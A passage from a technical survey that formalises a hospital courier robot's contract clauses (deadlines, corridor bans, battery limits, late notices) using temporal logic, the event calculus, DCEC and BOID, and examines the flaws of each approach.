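The formula ¬δ U h allows a handover at minute 30 itself but not at minute 31, because by then δ has already been true. Without a deadline, clause 1 would be just Fh, and nobody could ever show a breach, since the robot could always deliver later. For clause 3, by contrast, a single low reading proves a breach, but no finite record proves that the robot will keep the clause, because it has no end date.

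The two kinds of duty also need different evidence. The thesis *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting* (Lopes Cardoso, 2010) assumes that parties will report their own compliance because it is in their interest. One report of a handover settles clause 1. Lopes Cardoso considers breaches of prohibitions much harder to detect, since somebody has to observe actions that the agent would rather not report. For clause 2, someone has to watch the corridor for ten minutes.

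### The event calculus

Temporal logic expresses the order of events well but is awkward for calculating with clock times. Clause 4 needs such a calculation, because its deadline is five minutes after another clause's deadline. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, makes times explicit. It describes the world by events, which happen at particular times, and fluents, which are states that events start and end. It has five main predicates:

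- happens(e, t): event e occurs at time t.
- holds(f, t): fluent f is true at time t.
- initiates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, it makes f true.
- terminates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, it makes f false.
- clipped(t₁, f, t₂): some event ends f between t₁ and t₂.

Versions of the calculus differ slightly in how they treat the end points. One common version has these two axioms:

happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → holds(f, t₂)

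clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃e, t (happens(e, t) ∧ t₁ ≤ t < t₂ ∧ terminates(e, f, t))

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ↔ means "exactly when". Under the first axiom, a fluent started by an event stays true until another event ends it. If the robot enters corridor C at minute 4 and nothing has taken it out by minute 6, it is still there at minute 6. Another axiom covers fluents that are true at the start, such as the robot being in the pharmacy.

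The requirements of the first three clauses are now easy to write, with ∀ for "for every":

- Clause 1: ∃t (0 ≤ t ≤ 30 ∧ happens(handover, t))
- Clause 2: ∀t (10 ≤ t ≤ 20 → ¬holds(in_C, t))
- Clause 3: ∀t (t ≥ 0 → ¬holds(low_battery, t))

These formulae state what the robot has to do. To track which duties are in force, a programmer can treat each duty as a fluent too. The order initiates due(handover), and a handover or a cancellation terminates it. A rule then produces the breach:

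holds(due(handover), 30) ∧ ¬happens(handover, 30) → happens(breach_1, 30)

The event breach_1 initiates due(notice), which puts clause 4 into effect. The deontic cognitive event calculus has its own obligation operator, but fluents are enough for keeping track. Suppose the robot stays on its charger until minute 19 and then takes the corridor:

| Minute | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ward orders the medicine | The duty to deliver starts, with the battery at 42% |
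| 10 | The corridor ban begins | The robot is on its charger and complies |
| 19 | The robot leaves | Charging ends, with the battery at 80% |
| 20 | The corridor ban ends | The robot has kept clause 2 |
| 23 | The robot enters corridor C | No breach |
| 27 | The robot leaves corridor C | No breach |
| 30 | The deadline passes | The robot has breached clause 1 and owes a notice by minute 35 |
| 31 | The robot hands over the medicine | The delivery is late, with the battery at 68% |
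| 32 | The robot notifies the nurse | The duty to notify ends, and the robot has kept clause 4 |

The battery level changes every minute, but a fluent changes only when an event occurs. The simplest solution is to treat each minute of travel as an event that ends the current battery level and starts one that is a point lower. Charging events raise it by two points.

Whether a time limit includes its end point can change the verdict. A robot that leaves at minute 2 is in the corridor from minute 6 to minute 10. In this version of the calculus, an event takes effect just after it happens, so in_C still holds at minute 10 and the robot has breached clause 2. If the clause had 10 < t instead of 10 ≤ t, the same trip would be lawful, a difference that a drafter who writes "from minute 10" has probably not considered.

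The condition ¬clipped causes a deeper problem. The robot can conclude that a fluent still holds only if it establishes that nothing has ended it, and a list of known events does not prove that there were no others. Programmers usually add the assumption that only the listed events occurred. This is a strong assumption. If the ward's scanner misses a handover at minute 29, the program will wrongly infer a breach at minute 30.

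It therefore matters who may add events to the list. Lopes Cardoso describes an event-calculus system by Knottenbelt in which only authorised agents, such as a bank for payments or a delivery tracker for deliveries, can change the state of a contract. In the hospital, the designer would have to decide whether the robot's own report of a delivery is enough.

### What a missed deadline does to the duty

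The courier contract does not settle whether the robot still owes the delivery at minute 31. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, point out that ordinary duties differ on this. Submitting a paper after a conference's closing date achieves nothing, so the duty lapses. A traffic fine remains payable after the end of the month. Other contracts replace the original duty with a reparation. In the event calculus, the three accounts differ in what happens to the fluents when the agent misses its deadline:

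| Account | Original duty | New duty | The courier at minute 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Ends | None | Owes nothing |
| Persistence | Continues | None | Still owes the medicine |
| Reparation | Ends | Starts | Owes only the notice |

After a breach, a hospital needs the duty to deliver to persist and the duty to notify to begin, and none of these quite does that. The duty to deliver also needs a new deadline, or the robot can put off the delivery forever without a further breach.

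Defining such duties precisely is harder than it looks. Dignum and colleagues use a branching temporal logic, in which each moment has several possible futures. They write O_a(ρ ≤ δ) for agent a's duty to achieve ρ before the deadline condition δ comes true, and Viol(a) for "a is in violation". Let D_aρ mean that a itself brings about ρ, and let E(p U q) mean that p U q is true in at least one possible future. Their simplest definition is then:

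O_a(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬D_aρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol(a)))

In words, there is no possible future in which the deadline arrives, the agent has not acted and there is no violation. But the formula is also true whenever the agent is certain to act in time anyway, so a robot that is certain to pass the lift before minute 8 would have an obligation to do so.

Dignum and colleagues trace the fault to a missing link. The definition guarantees a violation if the agent fails, but it does not make failure the only source of violations. Their revised definition requires three things of every possible future:

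- The deadline arrives at some point, and there is no violation before it.
- If the agent has acted in time, there is no violation afterwards.
- If the agent has not acted in time, the violation begins at the deadline and lasts forever.

The duty persists after the deadline under the simple definition but always ends there under the revised one. The definitions also differ when the deadline never comes. If the pharmacy never closes, "Deliver before the pharmacy closes" is a duty that nobody can breach under the simple definition, and it is not a duty at all under the revised one.

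Like Anderson's symbol s, Viol(a) does not identify the clause breached, so under the revised definition a robot that delivers on time could never afterwards count as violating any clause, including the battery clause. Dignum and colleagues consider giving each obligation a unique identifier. But the logic would then treat as separate norms that ought to clash, such as a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying for conferences. They suggest giving violations the same parameters as obligations, though this would make the logic more complicated.

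The operator D_a raises a question about who has to act. If a porter carries the medicine up at minute 28, the medicine is on the ward, but the robot did not deliver it. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a co-author who writes the introduction that somebody else had promised. Whether another person's act counts as compliance depends on whether the duty is personal. A hospital presumably cares only that the medicine arrives, so the robot's duty should end with the porter's delivery.

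Besides triggering reparations, a breach can change what the other party owes. In *Modelling Legal Contracts as Processes*, Daskalopulu analyses a pizza order placed at 7 pm for £13.95, with a promise to deliver within half an hour or deduct £1. She represents a contract as a set of states, each with its own obligations, and the parties' actions move the contract from one state to another. If the seller breaks a term that the law treats as a condition, the buyer can end the contract and claim damages. If the term is only a warranty, the buyer can claim damages but still has to pay. The same delay under the same delivery clause can therefore lead to different states, depending on how the law classifies the clause.

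Daskalopulu reports a consensus that contrary-to-duty obligations cause no problems once time is explicit. This is plausible for the courier, because the duty to notify begins only after the delivery deadline. But suppose the hospital required a warning five minutes before the deadline whenever a delivery was going to be late. The robot would then have to give the warning while it was still obliged to deliver on time, so timing would no longer separate the two duties.

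### When the other party can still respond

Daskalopulu also argues that a breach usually gives the injured party the power to demand a reparation, rather than creating one automatically, and that party may decide not to demand it. Lopes Cardoso builds this choice into the definition of a breach. He finds the usual rule, that missing a deadline is immediately a violation, too rigid for business. He cites the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, which lets a buyer grant a late seller extra time and, in some circumstances, lets the seller perform late without asking.

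His obligations are directed. In slightly adapted notation, Obl(robot, nurse, delivery ≺ 30) means that the robot owes the nurse a delivery before minute 30. Four rules determine its status:

- If the delivery comes before the deadline, the robot has fulfilled the obligation.
- If the deadline comes before the delivery, there is a deadline violation, but the obligation remains open.
- If a late delivery comes before the nurse denounces the delay, the robot has still fulfilled the obligation.
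- If the nurse denounces the delay before the delivery comes, the robot has violated the obligation and can no longer fulfil it.

Suppose the robot arrives at minute 33. If the nurse has said nothing, the delivery still counts, but the deadline violation stays on record. If she gave up at minute 32 and sent a porter, the breach became final then.

Lopes Cardoso also allows a "liveline", a time before which delivery is too early. This is useful when goods are perishable or costly to store, and the convention lets a buyer refuse goods that arrive before the agreed date. The buyer can denounce an early delivery until the liveline. If the buyer has not done so by then, the obligation counts as fulfilled.

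His rough rule is that the other party should denounce if the late performance, plus what follows from fulfilment, is worth less than what follows from a violation. Suppose late medicine is worth 6 to the nurse at minute 32, nothing further follows from fulfilment, and declaring a violation gets her a porter worth 5. She should wait. If the medicine is worth only 3 by minute 40, she should send for the porter.

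A program that applies these rules has to record when events occurred. If it checks the contract only at minute 40, after a late delivery at minute 31, the rule "the deadline has passed and there is no delivery" finds no violation, because by then there is a delivery. Lopes Cardoso's time-stamped version tests whether there was a delivery before the deadline, so it finds the violation however late the program checks. However, the time-stamped rules as printed use strict inequalities, so a delivery exactly at the deadline counts as late, and a delivery exactly at the liveline receives no status.

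The scheme suits traders who want their deals to succeed, but it must be used carefully in a hospital. If a drafter makes clause 4 depend on a final violation, the robot owes the nurse no notice until she denounces the delay, and she may not know about the delay. Clause 4 has to depend on the deadline violation instead.

### Finding the step and the party responsible

A breach of a two-party contract may be the fault of either party. *Contract Automata* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2016) represents a contract as an automaton, a set of states joined by transitions, and labels each state with the clauses in force there. In one example, a user who accepts a music service's offer may play a piece up to three times, and each play moves the contract to a state with one fewer play remaining. The automaton tracks which norms apply as the parties act, but it does not block any action.

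Azzopardi and colleagues place some violations on the automaton's transitions and others in its states. A party that must perform an action breaches the contract on the transition where it fails to do so. The holder of a permission cannot breach it by doing nothing, but the other party breaches it in any state where it offers no way to perform the permitted action. An obligation also requires the other party to make the action possible. If a handover needs both the robot and a nurse at the hatch, and the nurse never opens the hatch, the nurse is in violation.

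The method marks each party at each transition as compliant, in violation, or in violation with a reparation to follow. It can also check whether a party is incapable of breach, meaning that no reachable state or transition puts that party in violation. This is a stronger result than finding no violations in one run.

Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, define the exact step at which a contract, until then undecided, is satisfied or violated. Their logic takes a record of what both parties attempted at each step and classifies the contract as satisfied at this step, violated at this step, or neither. They prove that a contract can be satisfied at no more than one step, violated at no more than one step, and never both.

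In their example, two robots have to lift a package together, and a robot that fails to help gets a second chance. Both robots charge at step 0, and one of them detects a package at step 1. It tries to lift the package at steps 2 and 3, but its partner does nothing. The violation occurs at step 3, because until then the partner could still have made up for its first failure by helping. The partner is to blame, but if the first robot had not tried to lift at step 3 either, it would have been to blame itself.

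An obligation names one party as its main subject. If that party does not attempt the action, it gets the blame whatever the other party does. If it does attempt the action and the other party does not cooperate, the other party gets the blame. When the clauses contradict each other, there can be a violation with nobody to blame. Kharraz and colleagues also count each party's repaired failures, so two runs that both satisfy the contract can have different scores. They limit their claims to causation and leave out intention and moral responsibility.

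The basic obligations in this logic last a single step, so a deadline has to be rewritten. Clause 1 becomes "after thirty steps without a handover, the robot must hand over the medicine at the next step". With steps numbered from 0, this correctly places the breach at step 30 and blames the nurse if the robot is at the hatch and she does not open it. But the obligation appears only at the last step, when a robot still in the pharmacy can no longer meet it. Blame also depends only on that step, so if somebody blocked the robot's way at minute 15, the robot is still blamed at minute 30 for not attempting the handover.

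An exact step also requires discrete time, because continuous time has no first moment after minute 30. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found that definitions that work for discrete time run into several problems in continuous time, and they built a new framework to deal with them. The courier's clock avoids the difficulty by counting whole minutes.

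### Pending, unavoidable and breached

A courier that is still on its charger at minute 19 cannot reach the ward before minute 31. It has not yet breached clause 1, because the deadline is minute 30, but it can no longer meet that deadline. An agent that classifies duties only as open or breached would miss this stage.

Let V₁ mean that the robot has breached clause 1, and let AFp mean that p comes true sooner or later in every possible future. While the duty to deliver is in force and the robot has not yet delivered, clause 1 can be in one of three stages:

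- Pending: E(¬δ U h). In at least one possible future, the robot delivers in time.
- Unavoidable breach: ¬V₁ ∧ AF V₁. There is no breach yet, but every possible future contains one.
- Actual breach: V₁.

The possible futures have to include everything the robot can physically do, with the contract held fixed. For a robot still in the pharmacy, the calculation is easy:

| Minute | Earliest possible arrival | Earliest arrival that also keeps clauses 2 and 3 | Clause 1 |
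|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | Pending |
| 5 | 17 | 28 | Pending |
| 10 | 22 | 28 | Pending |
| 18 | 30 | 30 | Pending |
| 19 | 31 | 31 | Breach unavoidable |

At minute 10, the robot should wait. If it left immediately, it could reach the ward by minute 22, but it would have to use the corridor during the ban. If it leaves at minute 16, it enters the corridor at minute 20 and arrives at minute 28. An agent that treated a pending duty as a duty to act immediately would breach clause 2 needlessly.

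Kharraz and colleagues define a related notion, a conflict, in which two contracts taken together are still undecided but every possible next step violates them. The courier's problem at minute 19 would not count as a conflict, because the definition covers only the next step and includes every combination of actions the parties might attempt, even those a real robot could not perform. The 12 minutes of travel time have to come from a model of the robot.

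Dignum and colleagues note that in continuous time a violation could be declared before the deadline, once success has become impossible. For the courier, it is better to treat impossibility and breach as separate stages. At minute 19 the nurse can still extend the deadline to minute 35, which makes the duty pending again, and a program that had already recorded a breach would have to withdraw it. The robot also still has a reason to leave at once, since a delivery at minute 31 is better for the patient than one at minute 50.

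Clause 4 doesn't help here, because it requires a notice only after the deadline. A robot that works out at minute 19 that it will be late can stay silent for eleven minutes, when the nurse might have sent somebody else. The hospital could add a clause with the condition ¬V₁ ∧ AF V₁, requiring the robot to warn the nurse as soon as a breach becomes unavoidable. To comply, the robot would have to keep checking its remaining routes while it waits.

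## An agent logic with beliefs, obligations and intentions

To warn the nurse as soon as a breach becomes unavoidable, the robot has to realise that it will be late. The event calculus can represent the deadline and the travel time, but not what the robot believes about them or intends to do about them. The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) adds operators for beliefs and intentions. It belongs to a family of logics that Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord introduced in 2008 to formalise the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief.

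### Sorts and operators

DCEC gives every term a sort, much as many programming languages give every variable a type:

| Sort | What it covers | Courier example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | People and machines | robot, nurse |
| Moment | Points in time | 30 |
| Event | Things that happen at a time | the start of the corridor ban |
| ActionType | Kinds of action, whoever performs them | deliver |
| Action | Events in which an agent performs an action type | action(robot, deliver) |
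| Fluent | States that events start and end | in_C |

An action is a kind of event, so happens(action(robot, deliver), 28) means that the robot delivers at minute 28. By contrast, happens(nurse, 28) is not a formula, because a nurse is not an event. The calculus then adds eight operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(a, t, φ) | At t, a perceives that φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | At t, a knows that φ |
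| B(a, t, φ) | At t, a believes that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | At t, a desires that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | At t, a intends that φ |
| C(t, φ) | At t, φ is common knowledge |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | At t, a tells b that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At t, a ought to see to χ if φ |

The time in an operator can differ from the times inside its formula. For example, B(robot, 5, happens(action(nurse, open_hatch), 28)) means that at minute 5 the robot believes the nurse will open the hatch at minute 28. Operators can be nested. For instance, B(robot, 32, B(nurse, 32, late)) means that at minute 32 the robot believes the nurse believes it is late.

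The obligation operator is conditional, like O(q | p), but it also specifies an agent and a time. Under the official grammar, χ must state that some agent performs, or does not perform, an action at some time. That agent need not be a, so the robot can have a duty to see to it that a porter delivers. If χ is negative, the formula is a prohibition.

The published examples go beyond this grammar. Bringsjord and colleagues give a household agent a duty to have every kind of supply in stock if a storm is coming, which is a state and not an action. The courier needs the same freedom, both for the battery clause and for deadlines. In this wider form, clauses 1 and 4 become:

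- O(robot, 0, order, ∃t (0 ≤ t ≤ 30 ∧ happens(action(robot, deliver), t)))
- O(robot, 30, late, ∃t (30 ≤ t ≤ 35 ∧ happens(action(robot, notify), t)))

### Why knowledge and belief are not ordinary predicates

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a short proof that treating "knows" as an ordinary predicate, like "is taller than", does not work, though it would be simpler. In the example, agent a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, and Moe owns the knife, but a does not know that Moe is the killer.

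1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))). Given.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)). Given.
3. Moe = owner(knife). Given.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)). From 1 and 3.
5. Contradiction, from 2 and 4.

The three premises can all be true, so the fault lies in step 4. First-order logic lets a reasoner replace a name with any other name for the same thing. This is safe in "Moe is taller than Ann" but not after "a knows that". Logicians call a context extensional if such replacements are safe and intensional if they are not. (The word has an s and is unrelated to intentions.)

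*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) gives the same proof about the manager of a team, and adds that the problem persists in more robust first-order encodings. A similar problem could arise with clause 4, because the robot may know that it must notify the nurse in charge without knowing that Ada is the nurse in charge. If K were a predicate, a designer who added the staff rota to the background set would accidentally give the robot the knowledge of whom to call.

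First-order logic can still be used here. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) note in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that a programmer can encode the entire proof system of a modal logic in first-order logic. This method is accurate but can be slow.

### The rules of inference

DCEC keeps all the usual rules of first-order logic and adds rules for the operators. These are the main ones:

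| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| R_K | K(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ | K(a, t₂, φ) |
| R_B | B(a, t₁, Γ), Γ ⊢ φ, t₁ ≤ t₂ | B(a, t₂, φ) |
| R₁ | P(a, t, φ) | K(a, t, φ) |
| R₂ | K(a, t, φ) | B(a, t, φ) |
| R₃ | C(t, φ) | Everybody knows φ from t on, knows that everybody knows it, and so on |
| R₄ | K(a, t, φ) | φ |
| R₁₂ | S(a, b, t, φ) | B(b, t, B(a, t, φ)) |
| R₁₃ | I(a, t, ψ), t < t′ | P(a, t′, ψ) |
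| R₁₄ | B(a, t, φ), B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)), O(a, t, φ, χ) | K(a, t, I(a, t, χ)) |

In R_K and R_B, Γ is any set of formulae that the agent knows or believes. The table gives simplified versions of R₁ and R₂. The full calculus states them as common knowledge, so each agent can also apply them to the other agents. R₁₃ appears in the form that Bringsjord and colleagues use.

In DCEC, perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true, so a misreading cannot count as a perception. If the robot's battery gauge is unreliable, a designer has to enter its readings as beliefs. DCEC has no rule for deriving knowledge from belief.

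Under R₁₂, if the robot tells the nurse that it is late, she believes that the robot believes it is late. Whether she believes it herself depends on further assumptions about how much she trusts the robot.

### From a duty to an intention

R₁₄ connects the contract to the agent's conduct. By R₁₄, if an agent believes that a condition holds, believes that it has a duty under that condition, and does have that duty, then it knows that it intends to do what the duty requires.

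Bringsjord and colleagues supply formulae for an agent in a car whose contract requires it to check the weather whenever it finds something unusual. The car passes a crowded shop, and the rules then yield:

| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(car, t₀, crowded → unusual) | Given |
| 2 | P(car, t₁, crowded) | Given |
| 3 | B(car, t₁, crowded) | R₁ and R₂, from 2 |
| 4 | B(car, t₁, unusual) | R_B, from 1 and 3 |
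| 5 | O(car, t₁, unusual, check), and the car believes this | Given |
| 6 | K(car, t₁, I(car, t₁, check)) | R₁₄, from 4 and 5 |

Here "check" means that the car's agent checks the weather at the next moment. The agent finds a storm, and a second clause then obliges it to tell the agent in the house.

R₁₄ requires the duty to be real, but the robot only has to believe that the condition holds. If a missed scan makes the robot wrongly believe it is late, it will intend to send an unnecessary notice. If it leaves the medicine on the wrong ward but believes the delivery is complete, it will not form this intention and will breach clause 4.

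A false belief about the duty itself has no effect in the logic. If somebody tricks the robot into believing that its contract requires it to take the medicine to the car park, R₁₄ does not apply, because no such duty exists. In practice, a program running on the robot can consult only its own data, so it will treat whatever clauses are in its background set as the real ones. The safeguard therefore depends on who can edit that set.

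### What the rules imply about belief

Under R_B, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. A courier with beliefs about its charge and the length of the detour also believes whatever they imply about its battery on arrival. No real reasoner achieves this. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* presents the rule as an idealisation that suits deliberate actors such as organisations better than people, and notes that even plain first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether one statement follows from others.

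The condition t₁ ≤ t₂ makes beliefs permanent. This is harmless for a true belief that is dated, such as "the battery was at 38% at minute 4". But the robot also keeps undated beliefs, such as "the corridor is empty", even if they later become false.

A false dated belief causes a worse problem. Suppose that at minute 5 the robot believes the corridor will be empty at minute 22. At minute 22 its camera shows a porter there. R₁ and R₂ give the robot the belief that the corridor is not empty, while R_B preserves the old belief that it is. The robot believes a contradiction, so by R_B it believes every statement.

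By R₁₄, the robot then intends everything its real clauses require, whether or not their conditions hold, so it intends to report being late even if it is on time. Because duties must be real, this affects only clauses that are actually in the contract. A working robot needs some way to give up old beliefs, which these rules do not provide.

### Intentions that always succeed

Under R₁₃, an agent that intends something later perceives it. Together with R₁ and R₄, this makes every intention succeed, because an agent that intends χ perceives χ and therefore knows χ, which means χ is true. As printed, the rule does not tie the perception to the time of the action, so at minute 1 the robot already perceives a delivery that will take place at minute 28.

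Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge in a parenthesis that the model leaves out agents that could fail to carry out their intentions. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) repeats the caveat. This is a large omission for contracts, because axioms R₁₄, R₁₃, R₁ and R₄ together imply that any robot that recognises its duty carries it out.

Three problems follow for the courier:

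- If somebody locks the pharmacy door until minute 20, the robot cannot deliver by minute 30. The axiom that agents do only what they can then implies that it does not deliver on time, while the rules imply that it does. An ordinary mishap has become a contradiction.
- Clause 4 can never apply to a robot that recognised clause 1, because such a robot is never late.
- The dyadic operator keeps apart the two conditional duties in Chisholm's puzzle, since the robot believes only one of their conditions. But the puzzle also includes the fact that the robot is late, and the rules exclude that fact if the robot recognised its duty to be on time.

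Researchers have used dialects of DCEC to model akrasia, in which someone gives in to temptation against their own principles. An akratic agent recognises a duty but fails to perform it, so those dialects presumably weaken at least one of these rules.

### Opposed duties

Suppose one clause requires the robot to enter corridor C at the next minute if the fire alarm sounds, and another forbids it to do so under the same condition. Let φ be "the alarm is sounding" and χ be "the robot enters corridor C at the next minute". The robot hears the alarm and knows both clauses.

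| Step | Formulae | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(robot, t, φ, χ) and O(robot, t, φ, ¬χ), both believed, and B(robot, t, φ) | Given |
| 2 | K(robot, t, I(robot, t, χ)) and K(robot, t, I(robot, t, ¬χ)) | R₁₄, twice |
| 3 | I(robot, t, χ) and I(robot, t, ¬χ) | R₄ |
| 4 | P(robot, t′, χ) and P(robot, t′, ¬χ) | R₁₃ |
| 5 | K(robot, t′, χ) and K(robot, t′, ¬χ) | R₁ |
| 6 | χ and ¬χ | R₄ |

The background set is now contradictory, so anything follows from it. The same happens if the duties have different conditions and the robot believes both conditions.

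The result depends on the version of R₁₃. In the appendix to *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, the rule covers intentions that an action happen but not intentions that an action not happen, and no other rule there requires intentions to be consistent. The derivation for the prohibition therefore stops at step 3, and the two duties do not produce a contradiction. This is little better for somebody drafting a contract, because the intention to stay out of the corridor has no consequences.

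DCEC's developers write that their conditional operator blocks the standard contradictions that arise from the one-place "ought". That claim does not cover the contradiction between opposed duties, which comes from how R₁₃ and R₁₄ use the operator's output and would remain under a different notation for obligations.

The 2019 paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues suggests a simpler alternative. Its small logic has only three operators, for belief, obligation and goals, and it replaces R₁₄ with this rule:

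From B(a, φ) and B(a, O(a, φ, ψ)), infer G(a, ψ).

G(a, ψ) means that a has ψ as a goal. No rule makes goals come true, so opposed duties give the robot two conflicting goals, and it has to choose between them. The rule also no longer requires the duty to be real, which makes it easier to run on a robot but means that false clauses can mislead the robot.

### Meaning by rules or by possible worlds

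DCEC gives its operators a proof-theoretic semantics. The rules for deriving formulae with B or O define what those operators mean, and a designer can add a new operator by writing rules for it. The first-order part keeps its usual semantics.

Most logics of belief and intention use possible worlds instead. The best-known ones for agents are belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) sets out such a logic, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention. An agent believes p if p is true in every world consistent with its beliefs, and intends p if p is true in every world consistent with its intentions. Each world is itself a tree of possible futures. Rao and Georgeff give intention equal status with belief and desire.

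Standard deontic logic treats obligation in the same way, and *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) still uses this approach. There, O(s′, s) means that situation s′ is deontically accessible from s, and φ is obligatory in s if:

(∀s′)(O(s′, s) → φ[s′])

When two duties conflict, no situation can satisfy both, so no situation is accessible and everything becomes obligatory. The same happens in standard deontic logic without the ban on conflicts.

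The main advantage of possible worlds is an independent check on the rules. A designer can show that a set of clauses is consistent by describing one model in which they are all true. In a purely proof-theoretic system, the designer has to show that no proof of a contradiction exists, which is usually harder. A designer could use R₁₃ and R₁₄ for a long time before noticing how they affect opposed duties.

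In *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1998) criticised most earlier formalisations of agents for lacking a strong semantics or a sound and complete set of axioms. Axioms are sound and complete if they prove exactly the formulae that are true in every model. Rao and Georgeff give such axioms for a family of BDI logics, and procedures for testing whether a formula can be true. Govindarajulu and colleagues left the corresponding proofs for their 2019 algorithm to future work.

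DCEC's advantage is that its formulae can quantify over rooms, supplies and moments, and can describe what one agent believes about another's beliefs. Contracts often need this expressiveness, even though it makes full decision procedures impossible.

The two approaches also treat intention differently. With possible worlds, an agent intends every logical consequence of what it intends, so a robot that intends to deliver the medicine also intends to deliver it or throw it away. DCEC has no such rule for the intention operator I, so Ross's paradox does not arise for the robot's intentions. However, a robot that intends "deliver and notify" cannot derive an intention to notify.

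*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes how programs built on the BDI model usually choose their intentions. The agent generates desires, which may conflict, and adopts as intentions only a consistent set that it believes to be achievable. A courier built this way could consider both fire-alarm clauses but adopt at most one. R₁₄ has no such selection step and turns every recognised duty directly into an intention.

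*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015) objects that BDI systems check for consistency only after the agent has settled on its desires and intentions, so an intention can contradict a belief until then. For contracts, a more basic problem is that the BDI model does not represent obligations separately, so an obligation has to be treated as another desire.

### Ranking the attitudes in BOID

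Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, added that missing component. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of rules of the form φ ⇒ w, and every rule has a number for its priority. The agent works out what to do as follows:

1. Start with a set containing the agent's observations.
2. Find the rules whose condition is in the set and whose conclusion does not contradict it.
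3. Apply the rule with the lowest number, and add its conclusion and the logical consequences to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears.

The finished set, called an extension, goes to a planner. A conclusion from one component can trigger rules in another, so the agent considers side effects before it commits. Broersen and colleagues give the example of a desire to visit the dentist, which can produce the belief that the visit will hurt but not a desire for pain.

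The order of the four components determines the type of agent. The 2001 paper considers the six of the 24 possible orders in which beliefs come first, because an agent that puts desires before beliefs engages in wishful thinking. "Social" agents put obligations before desires, and "selfish" agents do the reverse. "Stable" agents put earlier intentions before obligations and desires.

Suppose the courier has already decided to charge its battery to 100% before leaving. That takes 29 minutes, so it would arrive at minute 41 at the earliest. Its rules are:

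| Component | Rule |
|---|---|
| Belief | full charge ⇒ late |
| Belief | on time ⇒ no full charge |
| Intention | always ⇒ full charge |
| Obligation | always ⇒ on time |
| Obligation | late ⇒ notify |

If the robot follows the order beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires, it adds "full charge" and then "late" to its set. The duty to be on time contradicts the set, so the robot skips it and adds "notify". It breaches clause 1 and plans to keep clause 4. If obligations come before intentions, the robot adds "on time" and then "no full charge", and drops its earlier decision.

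BOID handles breaches much more naturally than R₁₃ does, because a rule that loses a conflict does not apply and no contradiction follows. If two rules in the same component conflict and have equal priority, the agent can calculate several extensions and select one. With the fire-alarm clauses, it would get one extension in which it enters the corridor and another in which it stays out. Broersen and colleagues list six ways of selecting an extension, including choosing at random, and admit that all have drawbacks.

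*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes BOID's priorities as predefined and static. This is a serious limitation when the priorities rank whole components. If intentions come before obligations, a decision to finish charging outranks every clause in the contract, however urgent. The paper also describes social BOID agents as always fulfilling their obligations, which is too strong. The courier that charges first is social because it ranks obligations above desires, but it still delivers late. Broersen and colleagues point out that social agents can violate obligations because of earlier intentions.

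*Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) also allows partial orders, in which desires and obligations, for example, have no general ranking. A later version, which Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) call BOID*, adds reasoning about future goals. Partial orders avoid some bad rankings, but they leave more conflicts for the selection step to settle.

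The original BOID also expresses much less than DCEC. Its formulae are propositional, so deadlines have to be part of the atoms, and it cannot represent the nurse's belief that the robot is on its way. An extension also does not record which component each conclusion came from. The late robot's extension contains "full charge", "late" and "notify", but nothing to show that the robot had a duty to be on time, so a cancelled order would still trigger a notice.

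## Choosing a goal from the belief that the contract will be breached

BOID and rule R₁₄ both start from a duty and work out what the agent should do about it. The 2018 definition starts from a breach that has not happened yet. Bringsjord and colleagues give each agent a contract c(a, t), which is a subset of Γ(t). The agent looks for a goal g such that:

B(a, t, ¬g → ¬⋀c(a, t+δ))

The symbol ⋀ joins all the formulae in a set with "and", and δ is a length of time. In words, agent a believes at time t that if g does not hold, its contract will fail at time t+δ. The agent then looks for a plan that achieves g.

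### A necessary condition of compliance

"If not g, then the contract fails" is equivalent to "if the contract holds, then g". The goal g is therefore something the agent believes is necessary for complying with the contract.

For the courier, "leave by minute 18" meets the definition, because a later departure makes it miss the deadline. But a robot that leaves at minute 10 and goes straight through the corridor also achieves this goal, and it breaches clause 2. Achieving the goal is necessary for compliance but not sufficient. If the robot does not stop on the way, its options are:

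| Departure | Route that keeps clauses 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Minute 0 or 1 | Corridor |
| Minutes 2 to 5 | Detour, with the battery charged until departure |
| Minutes 6 to 15 | None |
| Minutes 16 to 18 | Corridor |
| Minute 19 or later | None |
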